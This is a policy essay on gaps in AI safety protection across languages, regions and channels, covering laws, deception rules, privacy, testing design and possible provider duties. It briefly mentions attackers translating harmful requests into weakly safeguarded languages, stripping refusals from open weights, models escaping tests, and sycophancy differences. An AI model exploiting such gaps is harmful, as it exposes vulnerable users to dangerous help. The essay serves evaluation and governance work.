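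These cases could clarify how far the Act reaches, although they aren't about unequal safeguards. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations, which suggests that the location of the harm matters to it.

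Abraham and Bucknall point out a more basic problem: rules like these apply mainly to the model, while companies make many changes in filters, prompts and routing. They add that such rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without defining either word. Under the Code, a provider may have to update its report if the way products use the model changes materially. It is unclear whether removing a filter in one cloud region would count.

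### Rules on a service and its local users

Other laws regulate the product that people use. They can deal with filters, age checks and crisis help more directly, but each protects mainly the people in its own territory:

| Law | A safeguard it demands | Whom it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services that allow pornography or content encouraging suicide must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it | UK users of services for sharing content or searching the web |
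| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those specific to a region or language | Users in the EU |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service | Users in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI | Users in South Korea, including those of foreign companies |
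| China's interim measures on generative AI | Providers must stop illegal output, correct the model and report the matter | The public in mainland China |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring protection in each language. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each official EU language, which could reveal a filter that works in French but not in Maltese. However, this duty covers moderation of what users post, not a chatbot's own answers. It also doesn't apply to search engines, so it may not apply to ChatGPT, depending on how the Commission has classified it. ChatGPT's duties under the Act's strictest tier are also only just beginning, because companies have four months to prepare after the Commission designates them.

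In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under this law over the AI tool Grok. But these duties apply to the service, so a small company that uses the same model in its app doesn't have them.

Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a service also depends on what the service does. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another, search several websites, or can produce pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things could fall outside the Act, even if children talk to it about suicide. The British government said in February 2026 that it would extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots, so this gap may not last.

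If the Act does apply, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. However, a social network's duties cover only how it works in the UK or affects users there. The possible fine gives a company a strong reason to protect users in the UK, but the Act doesn't require it to give users in Kenya the same protection.

SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, regulates the company that offers the chatbot, even if another company developed the model. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and exempts those used only for customer service. A user in California therefore has a right to crisis referrals from a companion app, but may get none from a retailer's assistant that uses the same model. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a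 break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 243 doesn't set a standard for detecting suicidal thoughts in each language, so an operator's procedure could work much better in English than in Tagalog.

South Korea's law, also in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in the country. Some large foreign companies must appoint a representative there. The law's fines are small by comparison, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

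China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland took effect in August 2023. Under a supporting technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. These targets are a sensible way to discourage both harmful answers and over-refusal. But the rules also forbid political speech that other countries protect, so users may see censorship in a refusal that the Chinese government considers a safeguard.

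All five laws give companies a reason to find out where their users are. A company can usually comply by turning on a safeguard only where the law applies, so laws that raise protection in one country can widen the difference between countries.

### When a promise of safety misleads

Laws against false claims don't necessarily require a safeguard, but a company can break them by saying it has one when it doesn't.

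California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

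"Catastrophic" here means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could violate SB 53 by saying that its biology filters protect every copy of a model it offers when it knows that they don't run on one cloud host. A false claim about crisis helplines probably wouldn't violate the law, which doesn't cover harm to one person at a time.

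The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a wider range of claims. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry may not lead to a case, and nothing reported so far suggests it concerns differences between languages or channels.

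Under the FTC's longstanding approach, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them.

A general promise is therefore risky if it leads people to expect a protection they don't have. Suppose a health insurer in Washington, D.C. advertises its assistant in Amharic and says that "safety filters check every answer", but the assistant runs on Bedrock, whose filters for harmful content don't support Amharic. The statement is true if a filter processes each answer, but Amharic speakers would reasonably take it to mean that the filter works in their language. An advertisement saying only that the insurer "cares about safety"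 would be much harder to call deceptive, because nobody can test that claim.

Amazon's published language lists might protect Amazon in this example, because the insurer can learn about the gap from them. They would give the insurer little protection, because its customers are unlikely to read a cloud company's documentation. A warning has to reach the people who would otherwise be misled, in a language they understand.

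The same reasoning applies to deployment channels. If a provider says "our model" has protections for teenagers, but only its own app has them, a school that buys API access could be misled. The provider could probably solve the problem by stating clearly, beside the claim, that the protections apply only in the app.

Florida and eight other US states have made similar arguments in suing OpenAI over alleged harm to young users and its claims about ChatGPT's safety, according to CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado.

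These laws may also help some people abroad. The FTC can act against deceptive practices involving foreign commerce if important conduct takes place in the United States. It could in principle pursue an American company that misleads Kenyan users, though it has less reason to prioritize such a case. The laws also give companies a perverse incentive to reduce their legal risk by promising less instead of protecting more.

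### How privacy rules can limit safeguards

Account monitoring requires access to people's conversations, and privacy law limits that access. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, may collect only what it needs, and may keep it only as long as necessary. Health information, which can include messages about suicidal thoughts, has extra protection, and a company's legitimate interest in preventing misuse isn't enough by itself to justify processing it.

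These rules do not ban monitoring, but they can make a company keep less data, delay a feature or let some customers opt out of human review. A pattern of misuse spread over several weeks may then be harder to detect in Europe than elsewhere.

The case for these limits is strong. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and stored conversations can leak or end up with a hostile government. Monitoring also produces errors. Someone who writes about violence may be working on a novel, and a false report to the police can do lasting damage. People who fear being watched may also stop asking for help.

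A case in Canada shows how hard it can be to balance safety and privacy. OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account months before she killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Staff banned the account but didn't tell the police. The province is suing OpenAI over its failure to warn, and the province's independent privacy commissioner is examining how the company handled personal information. Machado told CIVICUS that the law should settle what evidence justifies sharing a private conversation, who assesses it, and how people can challenge mistakes.

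Data residency requirements restrict where filters can run, but the legal obligation is often weaker than deployers assume. The GDPR doesn't allow member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds, so it wouldn't by itself stop a Munich hospital from having text checked in Stockholm, though a contract, another law or the hospital's own caution might. The GDPR also permits transfers to countries whose data protection the Commission considers adequate, such as Japan and South Korea, and to other countries under suitable contracts.

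Still, there are good reasons to limit transfers. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. But US authorities can sometimes require an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe, so a hospital that gives up a filter to keep its text in Frankfurt may gain less privacy than it expects.

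Privacy law can also add safeguards. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, then restored it with an age check.

### Whether strict rules spread to other countries

Local laws might still protect people elsewhere through the "Brussels effect". The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced this term in 2012 for the way companies adopt EU standards worldwide without other governments requiring it. She set out five conditions:

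- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators are able to enforce the rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies can't escape the rules by moving, as is usually true of rules that protect consumers.
- Splitting the product by market is impossible or too expensive.

The last condition matters most here. A company compares the cost of extending a safeguard to everyone with the cost of maintaining separate versions, which is much higher for a change to the model's weights than for a filter. To use invented figures, suppose that extending a safeguard worldwide would cost $2 million, mostly in lost usefulness. If the safeguard is a change to the weights, a second model might cost $30 million to train, test and run, so the company would give everyone the safer one. If it is a filter, the company might be able to switch it off outside the EU for $50,000,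 and would probably do so.

Maintaining different versions of a model's weights is hard mainly because each version needs its own tests, updates and servers, though the retraining can be cheap. Filters are easy to vary because they are outside the weights, and companies already vary them by customer or country, as with Fable and Mythos. Age checks and helpline numbers are just as easy to vary.

OpenAI's response to Italy in 2023 fits this pattern. It introduced the age check for users in Italy and offered people in the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Around the same time, it gave users everywhere a setting to turn off their chat history, though it may have had commercial reasons for that as well.

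A country's rules on model weights can apparently affect users abroad, even where those rules are unwanted. Some of the political refusals in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 remained when people outside China downloaded the weights and ran them on their own machines. But other companies can remove restrictions built into open weights, including useful safeguards. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to remove the political refusals.

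Companies can also avoid a strict market. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute, if a developer explicitly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider under the AI Act. The provider's duties then fall on a business that may know much less about the model than its developer does.

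The EU's rules are therefore most likely to help people elsewhere by changing how companies train and test their models. Published safety information should also spread, because anyone can read it. Local filters, age checks and human review are much less likely to spread. Even the effects on training depend on credible EU enforcement, which the AI Office's limited staff may weaken.

### The New Delhi commitments

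Governments and companies have also tried to address language gaps through voluntary promises. AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026, around the time of an international AI summit in the city. The signatories recognised the need for stronger multilingual abilities and for tests that cover under-represented languages and cultures, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced models.

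The commitments could help speakers of Hausa or Khmer, for whom the AI Act does very little. But testing a model in a language doesn't oblige a company to fix the problems it finds, and no regulator enforces the commitments. Five months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum still described multilingual testing as limited. Most relevant benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and public tests of whether models will help with weapons and cyberattacks are mostly in English.

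Machado's general objection to voluntary commitments applies here too, since they bind only the companies that make them and don't guarantee equal protection in other countries. But a promise can acquire some legal force if a company uses it to win customers. A company that falsely advertised that it had tested its model's safety in Hausa could face a deception case in the United States, even though no American law required the tests.

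## How to test whether users are equally protected

Testing whether users are equally protected requires sending the same requests through the different routes people use to reach a model and comparing the answers. Companies that follow through on the New Delhi commitments will test their models in more languages, but a model that passes in every language can still protect users unequally across those routes.

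### What a system card leaves open

A system card reports how one version of a model behaved in the provider's tests. Users get whatever version the provider is serving that day, along with its current prompts, filters and routing. Unless outsiders can tell how the tested system relates to the one users get, a good result on the card is fairly weak evidence of how well users are protected.

Abraham and Bucknall examined that connection in August 2026. They scored nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and safety tests. The average score was 16.4, out of a maximum of 37 for most providers. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. They also scored seven hosts on four hosting criteria, and six of the hosts met three of them.

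The providers publish a lot, but little of it identifies what they are serving:

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| Version names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Change notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that exact version | 0 of 9 |
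| The dated version behind the chatbot | 0 of the 7 with a chatbot |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it doesn't specify which of the API's dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested model, because it names a fixed version. However, some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest across several internal versions, and outsiders can't confirm that the API runs the tested model with the same prompts and filters.

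A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek's API name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months. The host Replicate identifies versions more precisely by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, and it keeps old versions available.

One person scored every company. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently. The study relied on public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means that outsiders couldn't verify something, though the company may still track it internally.

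### What published tests have covered

Documents can't show whether users are equally protected, so researchers have started to compare channels directly. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the web interface. Across nine benchmarks, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability, but on the one that measures sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API.

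Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the web interface by adding publicly circulated copies of its system prompts to their API requests. For the five systems they tried this on, the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Testers therefore can't substitute the API for the app, even with a copy of the app's prompt. Part of the gap could come from different model versions, since the researchers couldn't confirm that both channels ran the same one.

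Some differences between channels are random. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, three times under each condition. On one benchmark, with web search off, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, two ChatGPT answers 8.2%, and an API answer and a ChatGPT answer 10.3%. If the researchers had asked each question only once per channel, the whole 10.3% could have looked like an effect of the channel.

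These were multiple-choice questions, and the models declined to answer in only six of 4,812 responses, so the study provides little evidence about refusals. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) made a more relevant comparison in *Dual Standards*. In October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through the API and the web interface, and concluded that the web versions were more cautious.

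How much more cautious depends heavily on who graded the answers. For ChatGPT, this is how often each grader thought one channel had moderated its answer more than the other:

| Grader | Web more cautious | API more cautious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, working together | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 18 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The human result could easily be chance. For Gemini, a specialised classifier gave the opposite result, marking 89% of API answers and 78% of web answers as moderated. Part of the disagreement between graders was over whether a warning counts as moderation. The study included no harmless statements, so it couldn't measure over-refusal.

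The direction of the gap can also vary by model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found social sycophancy more common in the chat interface than through the API for three of four models, but DeepSeek's rate of one kind, moral sycophancy, was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the chat interface.

Gaps between channels can also open quickly. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In the next round of testing, it still scored about 75 through the API, but its web average was 5.5.

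The largest test of location and language is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as *Dual Standards*. The team collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages, and queried the online models from up to 12 countries. In German contexts, 14.3% of replies were evasive or heavily qualified, compared with 24.9% in Zulu contexts. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics at a 74% higher relative rate for connections from India than from Brazil.

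That study didn't repeat its queries, so some of the differences between countries may be random. It tested the online models only through APIs. It also used VPNs to make users appear to be in other countries, which can show how a provider treats users in those countries but not whether a host's filter works in a particular cloud region. No published test appears to have covered channel, region and language together.

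### Designing a fair comparison

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published advice on multilingual testing for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of it would also suit tests of other harms:

- Test the model and the finished product separately. Otherwise, a tester can't tell whether the model or a filter failed, and so can't tell which to fix.
- Have native speakers write the attacks, including ones that mix languages or scripts.
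- Check AI graders against people in each language before relying on them.
- Publish results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often graders disagreed, instead of one total.

The Forum accepts that nobody can fully test thousands of languages. It suggests testing some languages thoroughly and setting a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify.

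Suppose a consumer group wants to compare one model in the provider's app, on its API and on a cloud host, in four regions and five languages. It could proceed like this:

1. Choose the settings and the smallest difference that matters before seeing any results. For the app, "region" means the user's country, while for the host it means the cloud region.
2. Write harmful requests and give each one a harmless twin. A request for help breaking into a stranger's car could have a twin about getting keys out of one's own locked car. Native speakers should check the translations and add local examples.
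3. Set up each channel as an ordinary customer would, and use the same system prompt on the API and the host. Then run the model without outside filters wherever the channel allows it.
4. Send each request to all the channels at nearly the same time, in a new conversation with memory turned off. Wang and colleagues held every request until all sessions were ready, then submitted them within seconds of each other.
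5. Repeat the requests, and record every block, error, retry and switch to another model.
6. Remove signs of the channel and region before grading, so that graders don't know which setting produced an answer.
7. Report the failure rate and the over-refusal rate for each setting.

Step 3 uses the same system prompt because otherwise the test might compare two deployers' instructions. The test should still leave the host's default filters on, since extra filters like Azure's are part of what the host's users get.

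The group should also repeat the test in one setting to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a model rank ten items, then sent 100 identical requests again the next day. The model gave the same full ranking only 78 times, although every recorded detail about the service was unchanged. In a later test, repeats on the same day agreed about as often as repeats on different days, so the model probably hadn't changed overnight. A safe-or-unsafe verdict should vary less than a ranking of ten items, since even in this study the top choice stayed the same 95 times.

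Grading errors can make protection look unequal when it isn't. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% in both English and Swahili, and an AI grader catches 90% of harmful answers in each. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in English and 4% in Swahili, it will report failure rates of about 3.8% and 5.7%. Hiding the channel from the grader wouldn't help, because the language is still visible. Testers would have to measure the grader's errors in each language and correct for them.

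### How many requests it takes

Safe models rarely fail, so a tester needs many requests to tell two low failure rates apart. If each setting gets its own requests, the number needed per setting is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 2% and 4%, the result is about 1,140 requests. Three channels, four regions and five languages make 60 settings, so the full test would take about 68,400 harmful requests. Giving each one a harmless twin would double that.

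The 68,400 requests would cost about €500 at the rate Lipphardt and colleagues paid, since they spent €5,104 on 700,000 replies, including the analysis. The app is a bigger obstacle, because automated use is slow and may break the provider's terms. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and at that rate the app's third of the requests would take 19 days without a break. Grading all 68,400 answers by hand, at two minutes each, would take 2,280 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

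Sending the same requests to every setting can reduce the number needed, because the tester can see which requests fail in only one of two settings. Suppose 1.5% of requests fail in both settings, 0.5% fail only in the safer one, and 2.5% fail only in the other. The failure rates are still 2% and 4%, but about 590 requests per setting are now enough, or 35,400 for all 60 settings. If failures in the two settings were unrelated, using the same requests would not reduce the number needed. This method probably helps more when comparing channels than when comparing languages, since translation changes the request.

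Testing in stages could save more. The group could write 1,200 requests, divide them into 12 sets of 100, one for each combination of channel and region, and translate every request into all five languages. This first stage takes 6,000 requests, 1,200 in each language, which is enough to detect a doubling of a language's average failure rate from 2% to 4%. Comparisons between channels or regions would be less precise, because each channel or region gets only 300 or 400 different requests, each in five languages.

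The second stage could send 590 new requests to each of the ten most worrying settings and to one reference setting. These 6,490 requests would bring the total to 12,490, less than a fifth of the original number. However, the 100 requests per setting in the first stage are too few to judge a single setting well. A setting that fails 15% of the time would stand out, but one that fails 4% of the time would produce about four failures, which is hard to distinguish from the two expected at 2%. The group could partly make up for this by always including in the second stage settings where the host's documentation shows that a filter is missing.

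Writing more requests is better than repeating a few many times. Sending 114 requests ten times each produces 1,140 answers, but a request that fails once is likely to fail again. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, those answers give only about as much information as 207 independent ones.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If all 60 settings were equally safe, comparing 59 of them with the reference at the 5% level would flag about three. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this across their 63 comparisons. The strictest common correction would raise the number of unpaired requests needed per setting from 1,140 to about 2,530. Using new requests in the second stage guards against false alarms with less testing, because a setting that looked bad by chance will probably look normal when retested.

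A test that finds no difference doesn't prove equal protection. If 2% of 1,140 requests fail in each of two settings, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 1.1 percentage points in either direction. With only 100 requests per setting, it could be nearly 4 points. A company claiming equal protection should state how large a gap its test could have missed.

### Permission to test, and when to test again

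Providers' terms may prohibit outsiders from running such a test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, despite scoring well on disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. A consumer group is much less likely to be treated as a competitor, but it can't rule that out.

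Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that outsiders can study public social media posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Researchers can partly get around this with test accounts, but these can't show how a chatbot responds to a user with months of conversation history. Belli also notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on companies to assess themselves.

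Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for outside testers who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Providers have a legitimate concern, because thousands of harmful requests from a new account look just like an attack. But it would be better to let testers give notice afterwards, because a provider notified in advance could treat their accounts differently.

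Testers also need to know when their results are out of date. Abraham and Bucknall want three kinds of change to trigger a duty:

| Change | What the provider would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| New system prompt, filter, routing rule, tool or similar component | Log and disclose it within a fixed period |
| Measurable drift in the model's behaviour under the same name | Update the documentation |
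| Large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |

The first rule would help most with the differences between channels and regions, because a host can remove a filter without changing the model. The proposal does not set exact thresholds. Companies could also learn to do well on a fixed set of test questions while getting worse on others. Regularly replacing the questions and keeping some of them private would make that harder.

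## What consistency providers should owe their users

A test may show that an assistant protects Hausa speakers less well than English speakers, but it can't determine what the companies behind the assistant owe their users. A company could promise the same safeguards, the same results, a minimum level of safety, or only honesty about the differences, and it could keep one of these promises while breaking another.

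### Four possible duties

| Duty | What it means | Who would carry it | What would count as a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same safeguards | Every route to the model has the same filters, monitoring and age checks | The provider for its own safeguards, the host for its filters in each region, the deployer for what it adds | A safeguard runs on one route but not on another |
| Equal protection | Failure and over-refusal rates differ between groups of users by no more than a stated margin | The provider for the model's refusals, and whoever controls the finished product for the overall result | A large enough test finds a gap wider than the margin |
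| Safety floor | The failure rate for each listed harm stays below a stated maximum everywhere, and local rules may add protection | The provider sets the maximum, and hosts and deployers keep the safeguards it depends on | The rate exceeds the maximum in any language, region or channel |
| Disclosure | Companies publish the differences and let customers choose | Each company for the safeguards it controls, with the deployer also telling users | A company hides a difference that matters or lets its statement go out of date |

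Hardly anyone seems to defend identical safeguards for every harm. The campaigner Rachel Morrogh objected to Grok's geoblock because people in countries without it could still make images of people in countries with it. Her objection supports identical safeguards in every country for this kind of harm.

Sabadin and colleagues come closest to advocating equal protection. They want companies to publish the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a headline result, and regulators to use that gap to judge whether a service protects all its users. They also warn that chance alone produces gaps. If ten languages had the same true error rate of 10% and each were tested on 100 cases, the best and worst results would differ by 9.2 points on average. With 400 cases each, the average gap would be 4.6 points. A duty of equal protection therefore needs an allowed margin and a minimum test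 size, or nearly every company would be in breach.

The safety floor has more prominent supporters. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for global safeguards and agreed limits on advanced AI. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes "red-line principles" that apply wherever the company's models run, including that the models must not enable terrorism, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction.

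OpenAI makes further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In those products, people should have easy access to safety-critical information, and ChatGPT should tell them when it has left something out for legal reasons. These promises don't cover someone who uses the same model through a retailer's assistant. The red lines also set no numerical thresholds. A single successful jailbreak could break them if they are taken literally, and it's hard to say what would if they are read more loosely.

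The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, is the main advocate for disclosure. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board asks AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and to name the country concerned. Abraham and Bucknall make a related disclosure proposal, that providers log changes to prompts and filters.

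### Testing the duties on one case

Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in English and 6% in Hausa.

The duty to install the same safeguards might change nothing, because a company could comply with a filter that catches nothing in Hausa.

The company would breach a duty of equal protection that allowed a gap of at most one percentage point between languages. It could comply by cutting the Hausa rate to 2%, by no longer answering in Hausa, or by letting the English rate rise to 5%. The last option would add 40 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful English requests without helping any Hausa speakers. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

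The duty could forbid levelling down by adding that no group's protection may get worse. Even then, it could count against real improvements. When Sabadin and colleagues tested guard models, the larger Qwen3Guard scored hateful messages above harmless ones more reliably than the smaller one in ten of eleven languages, and equally in the other, Hindi in Latin script. Because Hindi stayed at 0.54, barely above chance, while English rose from 0.73 to 0.84, the gap between the best and worst languages widened from 0.20 to 0.29. An equality rule based on this measure would penalise the upgrade, although no language scored worse. (With its normal settings, the larger model did miss more hate in Arabic, which is a better reason for concern.)

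Requiring a failure rate of no more than 2% in every supported language avoids most of this. The company can't comply by making its English safeguards as weak as its Hausa ones, though it could let the English failure rate rise from 1% to 2%. It could also still comply by ending support for Hausa.

Dropping Hausa could help or harm its speakers, depending on what they use instead. Suppose they send 1,000 harmful requests, 60 of which now succeed. If everyone switched to English, only 10 would succeed. If half switched to English and half to a less careful service that allows 15% of harmful requests, 80 would succeed. Dropping Hausa would also take the assistant away from people who use it for homework or business letters, who are probably the great majority.

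Two additions would make the floor harder to evade. It could cover every language the model answers in, including those the company doesn't list as supported. It could also limit over-refusal, so that a company whose model declined everything in Hausa would be in breach. Neither addition would stop a company from withdrawing the whole service from Nigeria and Niger.

Disclosure doesn't change either figure by itself. It could lead a bank in Kano to choose another model, or embarrass the provider into improving this one. But a person who speaks only Hausa may have no better option, and couldn't read a notice in English.

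### The case for consistency

The simplest argument for consistency is that users' interests don't depend on their country or language. Weak safeguards could harm a suicidal teenager in Kano as much as one in Chicago.

A provider could agree that users' interests count equally and still object that this doesn't justify unlimited spending. If protecting one Hausa speaker costs as much as protecting 50 Spanish speakers, a limited budget would do more good in Spanish. This is a fair objection to strict equality, but it is weaker against a minimum level of protection, because some repairs need little data. Aziz and colleagues closed about half of the refusal gap in small open-weight models with 64 examples per language.

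A second argument is that users can't see which safeguards are missing, so they can't avoid the product or press the company to fix it. Without a filter, a harmful answer may look like helpful advice. Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and it may be enough for a business customer with a technical team, but it's much less adequate for a frightened fifteen-year-old.

For some harms, everyone's protection depends on the weakest route, because someone who wants help making a weapon can machine-translate the request into whichever language works best. If safeguards fail on 1% of attempts in English and 6% in Hausa, and attempts are independent, 20 attempts will produce at least one harmful answer 18% of the time in English and 71% of the time in Hausa. Halving the English failure rate would achieve little if attackers could still use Hausa.

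The Hausa gap matters most for dangerous help that only the strongest closed models can give. It hardly matters for help that open-weight models can already provide, because an attacker can use one of those with no safeguards.

### What companies owe where local law is weak

Most laws on AI services protect people in one territory, so many users have no legal claim to any of these protections. The UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, describe what companies should do even where no law requires it. They create no new legal obligations.

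Under the Principles, a company has the same responsibility to respect human rights wherever it operates, even where the local government can't or won't protect people. That responsibility goes beyond obeying local law, so a provider can't justify a weak safeguard in Niger merely by saying that Niger doesn't require a better one.

Providers can have the same responsibility to all users and still use different safeguards. Under the Principles, the means of meeting that responsibility can vary with a company's size and the severity of the harm, which depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. A company that can't fix everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if it waited. On this basis, a provider should fix dangerous advice to suicidal Hausa speakers before it fixes needless refusals of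 jokes in English, even if English speakers bring in far more money.

The Principles also help divide responsibility between companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the UN's B-Tech project concluded that the Principles offer guidance for the whole generative AI value chain. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies them to organisations that buy and use AI.

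Suppose a clinic in Kano builds an assistant on a model that a cloud company hosts, and the assistant gives a patient dangerous advice in Hausa. Under the Principles, omissions count as well as actions, so the provider that trained the model might have contributed to the harm by releasing it without testing it in Hausa. The clinic probably contributed too, because it chose to offer the assistant in Hausa. Both should end their part in the harm and help put it right.

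If the host has only a business link to the harm, it needn't compensate the patient, but it should use whatever influence it has, for example by warning customers that its filter doesn't work in Hausa. If it had sold the clinic a filter that it knew didn't work in Hausa, its responsibility would be greater.

Companies should also check whether their fixes work, especially for groups at higher risk, and offer a way to complain. The United Nations lists language among the barriers that can keep people from complaining, so an English-only form would be inadequate for the patient in Kano.

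These expectations support a minimum level of protection much more clearly than equal protection. A company could meet them by avoiding and repairing harm while still serving some languages better than others. They also depend largely on companies' willingness to follow them. In CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026), Caio Machado makes a similar point about OpenAI's pledge to report more threats to the police. The company can change its threshold again, and no independent body can review its decisions or punish it for breaking the pledge. According to ReliefWeb, the Working Group has found that binding rules are becoming more common but are still fragmented and lack universal standards.

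### When protection may differ

Some differences in safeguards protect people better than uniformity would. A crisis message needs a local phone number, and adulthood begins at different ages in different countries. Providers can allow for this by setting a minimum level of protection everywhere and letting local rules add to it. OpenAI also lets localisation change ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. The company is testing a local version with students in Estonia.

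Professional customers also need different settings, such as the looser safeguards that Anthropic gives vetted security teams. Supporters of equal protection can accept these differences if they compare people with the same needs. A Hausa-speaking doctor should get the same settings as an English-speaking doctor, and a qualified Nigerian security team should find it no harder to pass the vetting than an American one.

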